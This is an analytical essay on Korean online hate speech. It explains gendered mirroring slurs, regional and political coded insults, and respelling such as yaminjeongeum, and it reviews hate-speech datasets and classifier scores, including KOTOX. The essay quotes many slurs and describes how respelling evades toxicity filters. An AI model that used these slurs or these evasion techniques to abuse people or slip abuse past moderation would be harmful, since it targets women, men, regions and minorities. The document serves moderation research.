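In 2005 a user of a photography forum posted a picture of a woman whose dog had fouled a subway carriage. Other users identified her and published her name and age. They called her *gaettongnyeo* (개똥녀), "dog-dung woman", a name that referred to one particular woman and something she was supposed to have done. Over the next few years, users hunted for other women who lacked *gaenyeom*, or common sense, and humiliated them in the same way.

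A woman had to do something to be called "dog-dung woman", but the newer term *kimchinyeo* could be applied to any Korean woman, because kimchi stands for Korea. Stories about individual women now served as examples of what all Korean women were like, and the stories did not have to be true. In one that circulated on Ilbe, a woman refused to lend her sweater to an injured man because it was expensive. Kim writes that she had actually given it to him.

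Both researchers connect the hostility to economic insecurity. After the financial crisis of 1997, secure jobs became scarce, and young men who had expected to support a family had to compete with women for them. The timing fits this explanation, but forum posts rarely show whether the writer has a job, and neither researcher tested whether men in insecure work wrote more of the abuse.

The change from a name for one woman to a name for any woman also matters for labelling. *Gaettongnyeo* attacks a person for an act, so it is offensive language but not clearly hate speech. *Kimchinyeo* insults a woman for her sex and nationality, even when the writer means only one woman.

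### How mirroring works

The women who replied in 2015 took a misogynist word, claim or post and swapped the sexes, but kept the style, including the swearing and the sweeping generalisations. The saying that women are women's worst enemies became a saying about men. Advice to women to keep house modestly became advice to men. Some words needed only one syllable block changed. Replacing *nyeo* ("woman") with *nam* ("man") turns *kimchinyeo* into *kimchinam* (김치남).

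Some posts in this style drew readers in with misleading titles. One widely shared title sounded like a man boasting that men are rational and, unlike girls, do not hesitate before acting. The post itself said that men simply kill people, and it cited a figure attributing 94 percent of serious crimes in Korea to men.

Jeong found that the mockery came before its justification as "mirroring". Users of a DC Inside gallery about male celebrities were already mocking Korean men, and they moved to the new MERS gallery because it was getting attention. They were trolling for fun. Some participants later adopted the term, which made the behaviour sound better, and journalists and academics largely accepted it. The early posts are therefore poor evidence of a planned feminist campaign, though many participants did become campaigners.

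Users also learned which insults got a reaction. In a cartoon that Megalians reposted as teaching material, a woman answers a man's complaints by mentioning rape and violence against partners, and he takes no notice. When she insults the size of his penis, he gets angry and leaves. Megalians called this effect *tagyeokgam* ("hit feel"), the satisfying sense of landing a blow. Some of the most popular insults chosen for their hit feel did not mirror anything.

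The closest pairs, most of them from a list in Kim's article, are as follows.

| Insult for women | Stereotype | Reply | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| *doenjangnyeo* (된장녀) | saves on lunch, spends on luxuries, expects men to help | *kkongchinam* (꽁치남), "saury man" | is too mean to pay for a date |
| *kimchinyeo* (김치녀) | judges men by their money | *kimchinam* (김치남) | judges women by their looks |
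| *mamchung* (맘충) | idle mother who spends her husband's money | *aebichung* (애비충), "dad insect" | does no housework |
| *boseulachi* (보슬아치) | uses her sex to gain favours | *jaseulachi* (자슬아치) | uses his sex to gain favours |
| *seonggoe* (성괴) | "plastic surgery monster" | *seonggoe* (성괴) | buyer of sex |

The two insults in the last pair are spelled the same, so readers and models need the surrounding text to tell which one the writer means.

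The most successful insult for men was *hannamchung* (한남충), "Korean-male insect", which users gradually shortened to *hannam* (한남). The short form abbreviates "Korean man" and is also the name of a Seoul district. The shortened word contains nothing an outsider would recognise as hostile, but forum readers still understood it as an insult.

*Hannam* also came to be associated with a particular face, through much the same process that produced *kimchinyeo*. An optician had posted a picture on his blog to show which glasses suit men with round faces. Female users, who did not know its source, adopted it as the face of the average Korean man. Somebody arranged twelve variations like the numbers on a clock, and people began saying which of their acquaintances was "one o'clock". Some men joined in and said which face was theirs. When the optician claimed copyright, users made replacement faces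 with the video game *The Sims*.

### The split that produced Womad

Users of Megalian.com had already argued about mocking dead people before they split over slurs against gay men. The disputed word was *ttongkkochung* (똥꼬충), "butthole insect", which began on DC Inside as a way to tease male fans of sports stars. Supporters said that a short, brutal word had more effect than an argument that men never listened to. The administrators replied that demeaning sexual minorities was not feminism. Jeong attributes their ban partly to the site's dependence on a donor with links to a feminist organisation. The users who left for Womad first gathered in a club on the portal Daum, then moved to their own website on a foreign server in February 2017.

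The mirroring defence does not cover *ttongkkochung*, because it repeats an insult that men had used against other men rather than reversing one they had used against women, as *kimchinam* does. Womad users also stopped presenting their hostility as parody, and many openly called themselves man-haters.

Womad posts became more extreme after the move. They included staged photographs of an abused cat, with the explanation that the cat was male, and secretly filmed footage from men's bathhouses. In May 2018 a user posted a photograph of a nude male model at an art class and ridiculed him. Police identified the woman responsible within days. Women held six mass protests in Seoul between May and December, because police had seldom acted so quickly when men secretly filmed women. The organisers kept their distance from Womad, although a post on the site had set off the protests.

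### "Feminist" as an accusation

Members of male-dominated forums meanwhile revived the old *kkolpemi* test. They accused users who disagreed with them about feminism of being Megalians (*megal*, 메갈, for short) and told them to leave, a practice known as "sniping at Megalians".

A person can lose their job over the accusation. In July 2016 the voice actor Kim Jayeon posted a photo of herself in a T-shirt with the slogan "Girls Do Not Need a Prince". Megalians were selling the shirts to pay for a lawsuit against Facebook, which had removed their pages while leaving up one called "Kimchi woman". Male players complained to the games company Nexon, which dropped her from *Closers* the next day.

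Megalian.com's logo showed a thumb and forefinger almost touching, a joke about penis size. A conspiracy theory now holds that feminists hide this gesture in advertisements. In 2021 the convenience-store chain GS25 withdrew an image of a hand reaching for a sausage, and in 2024 Renault's Korean branch faced a backlash over hand positions in its videos. The accusers rely only on resemblance, although people often hold small objects this way.

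### What the courts have decided

Article 311 of South Korea's Criminal Act makes it an offence to insult someone publicly. The Supreme Court of Korea (2022) described an insult as an abstract judgment or expression of contempt that alleges no fact but could lower a person's social standing. The case concerned two comments under news articles about a celebrity. An appeal court had acquitted the writer, partly because it thought the standard for public figures could not always be the same as for other people. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and sent the case back.

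The celebrity was the singer and actress Suzy, and one comment had called her a "national hotel woman" (국민호텔녀). The retrial court fined the man 500,000 won, half the first court's fine, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in July 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms Fine for Netizen Commenting 'National Hotel Woman' on Suzy*. The courts found that the phrase demeaned her by sexualising her and went beyond legitimate criticism. None of its three parts is a swear word, so a list of obscenities would not have caught it.

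A Korean court has also held that someone committed the offence of insult by telling another member of a group chat that she must be from Megalia or Womad. These rulings protect a particular person's reputation, but do not settle whether *hannamchung* or *mamchung* is hate speech when used against men or mothers in general.

### Exposure or hate speech

The best evidence that mirroring exposed misogyny is DC Inside's reaction. The site had tolerated *kimchinyeo* on its galleries since the early 2010s, but had banned *kimchinam*, the male equivalent, four days after the trolling began. The two words differ by one syllable, and the stereotypes are about equally contemptuous. Kim concludes that mirroring made misogyny visible by using its vocabulary against men, and many women say it changed their minds. At the end of 2016 almost half of Korean women in their twenties called themselves feminists,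 and a quarter of those credited Megalia. Its campaigns against illegal pornography may have persuaded them as much as its insults did.

The case against mirroring is that it insulted people who had done nothing wrong, since *hannam* also covers men who have never posted on Ilbe. Jeong, who is sympathetic to the movement, observes that the face meme fixed a stereotype of Korean men and met little criticism because people shared it as a joke. Jokes about *kimchinyeo* had spread in the same way. Kim also calls the strategy vulgar and divisive, though she denies any moral equivalence between the feminists and the misogynist groups. A parody depends on readers recognising the original, so once *hannam* spread to people who had never seen the exchange with *kimchinyeo*, it worked as a plain insult.

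Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to define hate speech. Some definitions, including one in a study for South Korea's National Human Rights Commission, cover only attacks on social minorities. Under these definitions, *hannamchung* is offensive but isn't hate speech, since men as a group have more power than women. A broader definition that also protects majorities includes *hannamchung*. The slur against gay men is hate speech under either kind of definition.

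### Parody, quotation or attack

Two groups that built Korean datasets chose the broader view. Kang, Kwon and colleagues (2022), in *Korean Online Hate Speech Dataset for Multilabel Classification*, collected comments from news portals and from forums that included DC Inside, Ilbe and Womad, and gave hostility to men its own category. They acknowledged the argument about unequal power but decided that a comment could stigmatise men regardless of the balance of power outside the forum. In *How Does the Hate Speech Corpus Concern Sociolinguistic Discussions?* (2021), Cho and Moon explain that people labelling comments on entertainment news were to imagine themselves as the target. Cho and Moon argued that an insult can cause mental harm whether or not its target belongs to a majority.

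These rules give a faithful mirror image the same label as its original. Cho and Moon's guideline counts as gender bias the claim that women are best off keeping house. The same claim about men would count too, even if a Megalian had posted it in 2015 as a parody. A platform might reasonably want that consistency, but a researcher could not use the label to infer what the writer believes, because it would reflect only what the sentence says about men.

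Quotation causes a different problem. A mother who writes that a stranger called her a *mamchung* is reporting abuse. Korean usually marks such reports with a particle after the quoted words, as in *mamchung-irago haetda* (맘충이라고 했다), "said I was a *mamchung*". A labeller who reads the whole sentence can see this, but a keyword filter can't. Parody has no such marker, and its clues may be in the thread or the forum itself. Kang and colleagues labelled single comments. They considered data built from whole conversations but doubted it would be practical, because it is hard to tell where one topic ends and another begins.

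Kang and colleagues did separate some uses of the same word by context. *Jaegi* (재기) ordinarily means "comeback", but it is also the given name of Seong Jae-gi, a men's rights activist who died in 2013 after jumping into the Han River in a fundraising stunt. Some women's forums used it to tell men to kill themselves. It later became general slang for failure. Kang and colleagues did not count it as hate speech in a comment by someone whose school grades had "done a *jaegi*". But a comment telling ageing *hannam* to do a *jaegi* scored 0.877 for hostility to men on their classifier, above the threshold of 0.5.

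Accusations of feminism show how much word choice matters. Cho and Moon put a comment consisting of the comedian Hong Yoon-hwa's name followed by "Megal?" in the most toxic class because it stigmatises her. Kang and colleagues' classifier gave the test sentence "Are you a feminist?" a score of 0.028 for hostility to women, which fell to 0.006 after further training. Low scores are sensible for a sincere question, but in a thread where users are sniping at Megalians, the question is the same accusation as "Megal?", and the classifier would still rate it harmless.

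Agreement among labellers does not prove that they have resolved such cases. Cho and Moon reported an alpha of 0.765 for whether a comment showed gender bias, against 0.496 for how toxic it was. But they had screened the labellers in a pilot, partly by checking whether each person's own criteria on gender differed too far from the guideline. Some of the agreement therefore comes from this screening. Labellers who thought mirrored insults were fair replies would have been less likely to pass.

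## Regional and political coded insults

Regional and political insults are harder to interpret than gendered ones, whose targets readers can often guess from *nyeo* ("woman") or *nam* ("man"). Many regional and political insults allude to a particular death, election or speech, and the words may name a fish, a time of day or a coffee shop.

### Honam, Yeongnam and Gwangju

Honam is the southwest of South Korea and consists of the city of Gwangju and the Jeolla provinces. Yeongnam is the southeast and consists of the Gyeongsang provinces and the cities of Busan, Daegu and Ulsan. Park Chung-hee, who seized power in 1961 and ruled until his assassination in 1979, came from Yeongnam, and his governments put much of the country's new heavy industry there. His best-known opponent, Kim Dae-jung, came from Honam. Since free presidential elections returned in 1987, Honam has voted overwhelmingly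 for liberals and Yeongnam mostly for conservatives. When Kim won the presidency in 1997, he took more than nine in ten Honam votes.

In May 1980 Chun Doo-hwan, a general from Yeongnam, extended martial law to the whole country. People in Gwangju protested, and paratroopers beat and shot them. Citizens then took up arms and held the city for several days, until the army retook it with tanks. More than 150 civilians died. The South Korean state now commemorates the uprising as a democratic movement. Many Ilbe users call it a riot, and some repeat the false claim that North Korean special forces took part. Spreading falsehoods about the uprising has been a crime since 2021, but a joke that makes no factual claim is harder to prosecute.

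### Names for people from Honam

*Hongeo* (홍어) is skate, which people in Honam eat fermented. The fermented fish smells strongly of ammonia. As an insult, the word means a person from Honam, usually implying that they stink or cannot be trusted. The comment "it smells of skate in here" may simply describe a restaurant, but under an article about a politician from Gwangju it is a regional slur. To recognise the slur, a reader has to know where both the dish and the politician come from, and the article may not mention the politician's home region.

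Other codes disguise the name of the region. *Rado* (라도) is *Jeolla-do* (전라도), "Jeolla Province", without its first syllable block. It looks the same as the particle *-rado*, "at least", as in *keopirado* (커피라도), "a coffee, at least". "Seven o'clock" (7시) refers to Honam's position at the lower left of a map of South Korea. *Kkabojeon* (까보전) shortens a phrase meaning "open it up and it's Jeolla", and users post it when they learn or assume that a wrongdoer was born there. It could be mistaken for the name of a dish, because *jeon* is also a savoury pancake. *Jeolladian* (전라디언), which adds the end of "Indian" to Jeolla, is much easier to detect because it has no innocent use.

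### "Democratised"

*Minjuhwa* (민주화), "democratisation", is part of the uprising's official name. In slang, someone who has been "democratised" (*minjuhwa-danghada*, 민주화당하다) has been harmed or treated unfairly. Ilbe labelled its downvote button with the word, so users "democratised" a post by voting it down.

The hostile sense is probably older than Ilbe. Some people trace it to 1991, when students who disliked campus politics used it to mock activists who had thrown eggs at the new prime minister. The newspaper Dong-A Ilbo traced it to the 2008 protests against imports of American beef. By 2012 the word was also school slang for a beating. The hostile sense now survives mainly on far-right forums.

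*Minjuhwa-danghada* is nearly always slang, because *-danghada* means "to suffer" something and it is odd to speak of suffering democracy. *Minjuhwa-sikida* (민주화시키다), "to democratise", is more ambiguous, because a historian could write it about a country. In May 2013 the singer Jun Hyo-seong said on the radio that her group, Secret, respected individuality and did not "democratise" its members. Listeners accused her of using Ilbe language, and she apologised. Her sentence makes little sense with the dictionary meaning, so she had probably picked up the slang, though not necessarily from Ilbe.

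### Roh Moo-hyun

Roh Moo-hyun, president from 2003 to 2008, was a liberal from Yeongnam. He killed himself on 23 May 2009 by jumping from a cliff, while prosecutors were investigating bribery allegations that involved his family. Many forum jokes about him refer to the fall. Ilbe users call 23 May "the day of gravity".

| Code | Allusion | Innocent use |
|---|---|---|
| *unji* (운지) | the fall, through an old advertisement for a drink called Unjicheon | fingering on a musical instrument; a medicinal mushroom |
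| *jungnyeok* (중력), "gravity" | the fall | physics |
| *nomu* (노무) | the first two blocks of Roh's name, put in place of *neomu* (너무), "too" or "very" | "labour", as in labour law |
| *Noala* (노알라) | a picture of Roh's face merged with a koala's | none |

The surrounding words usually show what *nomu* means. In a sentence about wages it means "labour", but that meaning doesn't fit where the word has to mean "very". *Unji* is harder to interpret because forum users also apply it to other falls, such as a drop in a share price. A reader who doesn't know the allusion could take that for financial jargon and miss the mockery.

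### Mocking the dead

Insults aimed at the Gwangju victims often describe them as goods. In November 2013 a man went on trial for posting a photograph of a victim's coffin with a caption presenting it as a parcel sent cash on delivery. Ilbe users similarly used *eomuk* (어묵), "fishcake", for the 304 people who died when the ferry *Sewol* sank in 2014, most of them pupils on a school trip. The words for "parcel" and "fishcake" are everyday vocabulary, and the coffin insult also depended on the photograph.

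Ko Jeong-eon (2026) reported in *광주제일고-배재고 학생들, 5·18민주묘지 함께 참배* that on 29 June 2026, baseball players from Paichai High School in Seoul chanted "let's go to Starbucks" and "Tank Day" from their dugout during a national tournament game against Gwangju Jeil High School. The insult depended on the audience, because the chants recalled an earlier controversy that linked the coffee chain and the phrase "Tank Day" to the anniversary of the uprising in Gwangju, which the army had retaken with tanks. The Korea Baseball Softball Association banned the team for six months.

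The association collected statements from 36 players, and HuffPost Korea reported that many denied knowing that the phrases they had shouted demeaned the uprising. One wrote that he had not known what had happened at Starbucks either. Other players did know. One had heard that the chant was about Gwangju and thought the team shouldn't use it, and another had told his teammates to stop. People online asked why anyone who didn't know its meaning would have picked that chant for that opponent. According to Park Ah-reum (2026), in *'5·18 비하 구호 논란' 배재고, 광주일고 방문 사과 제안*, the education office that visited the school thought some players had joined in on impulse, without knowing the history.

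These accounts are compatible, because a few players who understand a chant can start it and the others can repeat it for fun. Koo Ye-ji (2026) reported in *‘5·18 민주화운동 조롱’ 배재고 사태가 드러낸 ‘놀이’가 된 혐오표현* that teachers interviewed after the game said hate expressions were spreading among teenagers as a form of play and that they had no good way to deal with it. The players visited the May 18 cemetery with the Gwangju team on 6 July. Three days later, the associations of the bereaved, the wounded and other participants in the uprising asked for leniency so that Paichai could play in its next tournament.

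"Let's go to Starbucks" contains no wording that a classifier could learn to flag as toxic in general. Even a Korean reader had to know about a recent controversy and the opposing team's home city to recognize the insult.

### The ending *-no* in southeastern dialect

The most disputed code is the sentence ending *-no* (노). Forum users adopted it to mock former president Roh Moo-hyun, whose surname is also 노 and who spoke with the accent of Yeongnam, in the southeast. Millions of people there use the ending every day with no such intention.

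Standard Korean uses the same endings for yes/no questions and for questions with a question word such as "what" or "why". The South Gyeongsang dialect uses different ones, which the linguist Chung Sung-yeo tabulated in a 2015 talk, *現代韓国語の疑問形式-kkaの成立と文タイプ*. After a verb, a yes/no question ends in *-na* and one with a question word ends in *-no*. After a noun, the endings are *-ga* and *-go* respectively. Korean of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries made much the same distinction, which the standard language has since lost.

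| Meaning | Standard Korean | South Gyeongsang |
|---|---|---|
| Have you eaten? | *bap meogeonni* (밥 먹었니) | *bap meogeonna* (밥 먹었나) |
| What did you eat? | *mwo meogeonni* (뭐 먹었니) | *mwo meogeonno* (뭐 먹었노) |
| Did you eat something? | *mwo meogeonni* (뭐 먹었니) | *mwo meogeonna* (뭐 먹었나) |
| Is this a book? | *igeo chaegini* (이거 책이니) | *igeo chaegiga* (이거 책이가) |
| What is this? | *igeo mwoni* (이거 뭐니) | *igeo mwogo* (이거 뭐고) |

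The distinction is useful because *mwo* means both "what" and "something". Speakers of standard Korean use intonation to show which meaning they intend in a question. Intonation disappears in writing, but southeastern speakers can still mark the difference there.

Sentences ending in *-no* can be rhetorical questions or exclamations as well as requests for information. *The concord of question/indefinite expressions*, a linguistics paper on the Gyeongsang dialect, proposes that speakers prefer *-no* to *-na* in rhetorical questions. Exclamations are similar. *Wa iri chumno* (와 이리 춥노) literally means "why is it so cold?", but people say it to complain about the weather. Some speakers drop *wa iri* ("why so") and say only *chumno* (춥노), which is still an exclamation but lacks the question word that would justify the ending.

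On Ilbe, users attach *-no* to almost anything, including plain statements. *Na bap meogeonno* (나 밥 먹었노), meant as "I've eaten", is neither a question nor an exclamation, so the dialect rule doesn't account for it. A careful reader can therefore identify many sentences as either dialect or Ilbe usage. Exclamations without a question word are harder to classify, and a pop singer used one in the summer of 2026.

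### The accusation against Woni

Woni, a member of the girl group Rescene, comes from Geoje, an island city in South Gyeongsang, and often speaks dialect in her videos. On 28 June 2026 a producer on her YouTube channel heard a rattle and said *museomno* (무섭노), roughly "that's scary". Woni repeated the word and added that even the lighting was scary. iNews24 reported that on 1 July Kim Hyun-ji, a documentary-maker at a South Gyeongsang broadcaster, criticised the exchange on social media as Ilbe-style hate speech. Kim did not name Woni, but people quickly identified the singer.

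Politicians then made the dispute much bigger (So Jin-young, 2026, *“일베 용어” vs “사투리”*). Cho Kuk, the former justice minister, published a way to tell Busan dialect from Ilbe's use of *-no*. Lee Jun-seok, the leader of the conservative Reform Party, accused Cho's side of branding people, according to iNews24. In a public poll by the Reform Party, 56 percent considered *무섭노* dialect and 17 percent considered it Ilbe language (Jo Kyung-geon, 2026, *'무섭노' 여론조사 해보니*). The party had already taken a side, and a poll of people who mostly don't speak the dialect cannot establish how it works.

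The linguistic evidence favours Woni. The National Institute of Korean Language's open online dictionary defines *-no* as a Gyeongsang ending for questions that contain a question word, which would count against her if read strictly. But the institute declined to apply the definition to the dispute, saying that scholars differed and that its online advice service did not cover the correct use of regional dialect. Shin Ji-young, a professor of Korean at Korea University, argued that *museomno* was a dialect exclamation and not hate speech. Seoul Shinmun reported that the institute's own survey material contained examples of *-no* without a question word. According to Pressian, Geoje's city government called the expression everyday dialect and objected to a political reading of it.

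Dialect speakers themselves disagreed, which helps explain how a broadcaster from the region could make the accusation sincerely. The person who had asked the institute about *-no* came from the north of North Gyeongsang and had said *museomno* since childhood, but acknowledged that some other people from the southeast found such forms awkward. The columnist Lee Seul-gi, who grew up in Jinhae, on the South Gyeongsang coast, wrote in Hankyoreh 21 that *museomno* was unfamiliar to her, but that she could speak only for her own area in the 1990s and 2000s. She accepted that people in Gyeongsang also use the form without *wa iri*.

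Lee had hidden her accent since moving to Seoul for university, and her first reaction to the video was relief at hearing a young woman speak with a stronger one. She blamed Ilbe for the confusion, writing that more than a decade of indiscriminate use there and in memes on other forums had made the two kinds of *-no* hard to tell apart. Even a clear breach of the dialect rule is therefore weak evidence that the writer reads Ilbe, and correct grammar doesn't rule it out, since an Ilbe user from Busan can write good dialect.

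Around a quarter of South Koreans live in Yeongnam. A classifier that learned from Ilbe posts to treat the ending *-no* as a sign of abuse would penalise ordinary writing from that region. A classifier that ignored the ending would miss very little abuse, because an otherwise harmless sentence seldom needs removing for its last syllable.

### Insults for southeasterners and conservatives

People from Yeongnam are targets too. Some forum users call them *gwamegi* (과메기), after the half-dried fish that is a speciality of the port of Pohang, in response to *hongeo*. *Ssangdo* (쌍도) is the end of *Gyeongsang-do* with its first consonant hardened, so that it sounds like a coarse word for a low-born person. It would also be a natural name for a pair of islands. *Tonggui* (통구이), "whole roast", is a way of cooking chicken or pork, but some users apply it to the people who died in the Daegu subway fire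 of 2003.

Other insults target a political camp, though many people who use them also equate the camp with a region. *Sukkol* (수꼴), clipped from a phrase meaning "reactionary blockhead", is the counterpart of *jwappal* aimed at conservatives. *Tochak waegu* (토착왜구), "native Japanese pirates", accuses conservatives of siding with Japan. *Waegu* alone is the normal historical term for the pirates who raided Korea's coasts, and adding *tochak* ("native") makes it an insult. *Gukjim* (국짐) changes one syllable block in *Gukhim* (국힘), the short name of the conservative People Power Party, turning "power" into "burden".

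*Ijjik* (2찍), "number-two stamper", is an insult that opponents of Yoon Suk Yeol began to use for his voters. Korean voters stamp a box beside a candidate's number, and the parties in parliament receive numbers in order of size. Yoon was number two in 2022. His voters called Lee Jae-myung's voters *iljjik* (1찍) in return. In March 2024 Lee, then leader of the opposition and now president, jokingly asked a man in a restaurant whether he was an *ijjik*, and apologised the next day. An election official explaining how to stamp number two would use the same verb and numeral.

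A name that supporters choose for themselves can become an insult. Young women who backed Lee Jae-myung in 2022 called themselves *gaettal* (개딸), short for "daughters of reform". *Gae* also means "dog", and Lee's opponents soon used *gaettal* for any fanatical supporter of his. Both uses are spelled the same, so a reader needs to know the writer's politics to tell them apart.

"Ilbe" has also become this kind of insult. After the Paichai game, people placed wreaths outside the school, and the singer Harim criticised them. HuffPost Korea reported that some people then called him Ilbe and others called him a leftist, although he is a relative of a victim of the uprising. Labelling a comment as an attack because it names the forum would be a mistake in many news discussions, but "are you Ilbe?" is an accusation, like "Megal?" in arguments about feminism.

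### Chinese and Korean-Chinese people

*Jjangkkae* (짱깨) comes from a Chinese word for a shopkeeper. It is a slur for Chinese people, but Koreans also use it, crudely, for the black-bean noodles that Chinese restaurants deliver, as when someone suggests ordering *jjangkkae*. A classifier might reasonably flag both uses, though only the first is an attack on people.

*Joseonjok* (조선족) is China's official name for its ethnic Korean minority, many of whom work in South Korea. Some South Koreans use it as a neutral description, while others avoid it because it is often used with contempt, and prefer *jungguk dongpo* (중국동포), "compatriots from China". In early 2020, a rumour spread that *Joseonjok* and Chinese students were secretly manipulating Korean online opinion in favour of the liberal government. Its believers called this "China Gate". Since then, commenters have also called each other *Joseonjok*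 to dismiss liberal opinions as foreign propaganda, regardless of the target's ancestry.

The rumour also produced a coded phrase, *naneun gaeinio* (나는 개인이오), "I am an individual". Forum users had posted disguised links to websites that the Chinese authorities block, hoping to expose Chinese commenters, and somebody who clicked supposedly replied with this phrase in a panic. The ending *-io* sounds old-fashioned in Seoul, and Koreans associate it with the speech of ethnic Koreans in China. Readers who know the story take the sentence as mockery of a suspected Chinese agent. Anyone else would see a stiff but harmless remark, or perhaps a line from a historical drama.

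These accusations became more prominent after Yoon declared martial law in December 2024. In January 2025 an online newspaper reported that troops had arrested 99 Chinese spies at a building of the National Election Commission. The commission and the American military in Korea both denied it, but some of Yoon's supporters kept repeating the story. They also claimed that Chinese people were working at the Constitutional Court, which was then deciding whether to remove him. The word *hwagyo* (화교) ordinarily just describes ethnic Chinese who live outside China, as in an article about the history of Incheon's Chinatown, but in these arguments it can be an accusation that a judge or politician is secretly Chinese.

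## Respelled words and what they do to detection

Most coded insults keep their ordinary spelling and depend on what the reader knows. Forum users can also respell a well-known insult so that a filter misses it. This is less common than slang. Altered profanity and slang made up only about 3 percent of the comments that Jeon and colleagues sorted. But respelling is easier to study, because a program can alter a sentence's spelling without changing its meaning. Researchers can then give a classifier both versions and attribute any difference in the score to the spelling. They can't do this with *hongeo*, because the fish and the slur share one spelling.

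### Why Korean readers can still read it

Korean consonants come in sets that sound and look alike, such as ㄱ (*g*), ㅋ (*k*) and ㄲ (*kk*), and readers can usually still sound out a word when a writer swaps one for another. Writers can also spell by ear, because standard spelling does not always follow pronunciation. Linguists usually describe Hangul as a system that gives each unit of meaning one fixed spelling, even where its sound changes. *Hangul* (2024), an article in *Korean Linguistics*, argues that this is true of the consonants but that vowels follow the sound. *Harabeoji* (할아버지), "grandfather", has an *l* at the end of its first syllable block, which speakers carry over into the second, so the misspelling 하라버지 matches the pronunciation.

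Readers can also recognise a Korean syllable block by its outline. In *Korean Alphabet at Play*, Choi (2024) compares Korean wordplay with Leet, the English practice of writing "have" as "HAv3". Leet replaces single letters with lookalikes and keeps the pronunciation. Korean writers change whole blocks, so the new word would sound quite different if read aloud, but readers still recognise the original. Choi argues that the square blocks let Korean readers recognise a word by the shape of its syllables as well as by its letters.

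Korean's flexible spacing helps too, since readers are used to working out where words begin and end. Many Koreans also know some Chinese characters and the Latin alphabet from school, so they can read a word that mixes scripts.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KOTOX*, an updated version of their study of obfuscation rules, sort the alterations into five categories.

| What changes | Ordinary spelling | Altered spelling | Why it stays readable |
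|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 할아버지, "grandfather" | 하라버지 | It sounds the same |
| Shape | 야구, "baseball" | OF구 | "OF" looks like 야 |
| Script | 수상해, "suspicious" | 水상해 | Koreans read the Chinese character for "water" as *su* |
| Order and spacing | 이번 주말에, "this weekend" | 번이 말주에 | The same blocks are all there |
| Added symbols | 맛있는 밥, "a tasty meal" | 맛있는 ♡밥♡ | Readers ignore the hearts |

### Yaminjeongeum

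The best-known form of Korean respelling is *yaminjeongeum* (야민정음), which replaces syllable blocks with others that look similar. *Meongmeongi* (멍멍이), "doggy", becomes *daengdaengi* (댕댕이), because 멍 and 댕 have almost the same outline. The name combines *Hunminjeongeum*, the original name of Hangul, with DC Inside's baseball gallery, where users popularised the practice.

Much of this respelling is ordinary humour. *Mutilating Hangeul*, a 2022 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, mentions its use in advertisements for food and travel. The girl group Apink styled the title of its song "Eung Eung" (응응) as "%%". The post also says that because altered words are harder to search for, people use them to attack politicians and celebrities or to post hate speech without attracting outsiders. A commenter pointed out that the practice is not confined to the right, since opponents of President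 Yoon Suk Yeol had made a nickname by turning his surname upside down.

Before Hangul Day in 2022, the National Institute of Korean Language asked its Twitter followers what they thought of *yaminjeongeum* and gave *daengdaengi* as an example. People complained that the state's language regulator was endorsing the destruction of Hangul, and the institute deleted the post after two hours and cancelled the event. An official explained that the staff had thought of it as wordplay until followers told them where it came from. Lim (2022), in *What is 'daengdaengi?'*, quotes an interviewee named Oh, who said that not all of these words were made for hate and wanted people to take the slang away from haters rather than stigmatise it.

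A classifier that treated unusual spelling as a warning sign would therefore flag many people who are only talking about their dogs.

### How Lee and colleagues built KOTOX

Lee and colleagues started with 7,555 pairs from K/DA, each with a neutral sentence and a toxic version written by a language model. Three Korean annotators checked every pair separately, and 5,160 pairs passed all three. The researchers then dropped very short sentences and kept only one toxic version of each neutral sentence, which left 2,294 pairs. They altered each pair three times, combining two, three or four of 17 rules, to get 6,882 altered pairs. Software applied most of the rules, and a small OpenAI language model handled those that needed judgment, such as replacing a Korean word with a foreign one.

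KOTOX applies the same respelling rules to both sentences in a pair, so a classifier can't do well on it just by learning that strange spelling means abuse.

KOTOX's annotators rejected sentences with invented words, as well as toxic sentences that were not explicitly offensive or that read like neutral ones. This made the labels more reliable, but it must have removed many of the coded insults that are hardest to recognise. KOTOX therefore mainly measures what respelling does to insults that are fairly obvious in ordinary spelling.

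### Which classifiers they tested

The results table in KOTOX lists three classifiers, HateBERT, offensiveRoBERTa and toxicity-xlmr-v2, but the names are a poor guide to what the models are.

The HateBERT file that Lee and colleagues cite is a pretrained English model, according to Caselli, Basile and colleagues. It predicts missing words and has no trained layer for classifying text as toxic. Its developers released the versions fine-tuned as classifiers separately. HateBERT's scores before fine-tuning are therefore almost no evidence of how an English toxicity classifier handles Korean.

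For offensiveRoBERTa, KOTOX cites Unitary's *multilingual-toxic-xlm-roberta*, which is built on XLM-R. Its appendix also describes the model as multilingual and says it covers 15 languages, but Unitary's own *How well can we detoxify comments online?* lists seven, and Korean isn't one of them. The figure of 15 belongs to toxicity-xlmr-v2, TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025), which covers Japanese and Chinese but not Korean.

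If the footnotes are right, Lee and colleagues tested two multilingual classifiers and one English model. They also state that none of the three was pretrained on Korean, but this is wrong for the two built on XLM-R, which was pretrained on text in 100 languages, including Korean. These two classifiers lacked Korean toxicity labels.

### What respelling did to the scores

Each cell below gives the F1 score on ordinary spelling, then on altered spelling.

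| Fine-tuned on | HateBERT | Unitary | TextDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 36.56 / 36.28 | 33.29 / 33.61 | 79.28 / 56.80 |
| Korean in ordinary spelling | 76.69 / 65.88 | 91.86 / 69.98 | 95.06 / 53.66 |
| Korean in altered spelling | 77.19 / 71.65 | 92.02 / 84.97 | 96.30 / 89.57 |
| both | 78.44 / 71.32 | 92.68 / 86.94 | 96.16 / 88.13 |

Before any Korean fine-tuning, the TextDetox classifier scored more than 22 points lower on altered spelling than on ordinary spelling. After fine-tuning on ordinary Korean, the gap grew to more than 41 points, and the classifier scored only 53.66 on altered spelling. Random guessing would score about 50 on a test set that is half toxic. A developer who tested only ordinary spelling would have missed this weakness and thought the classifier was nearly finished.

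Fine-tuning on altered text helped a great deal. The TextDetox classifier reached 89.57 on altered spelling, and its score on ordinary spelling didn't suffer.

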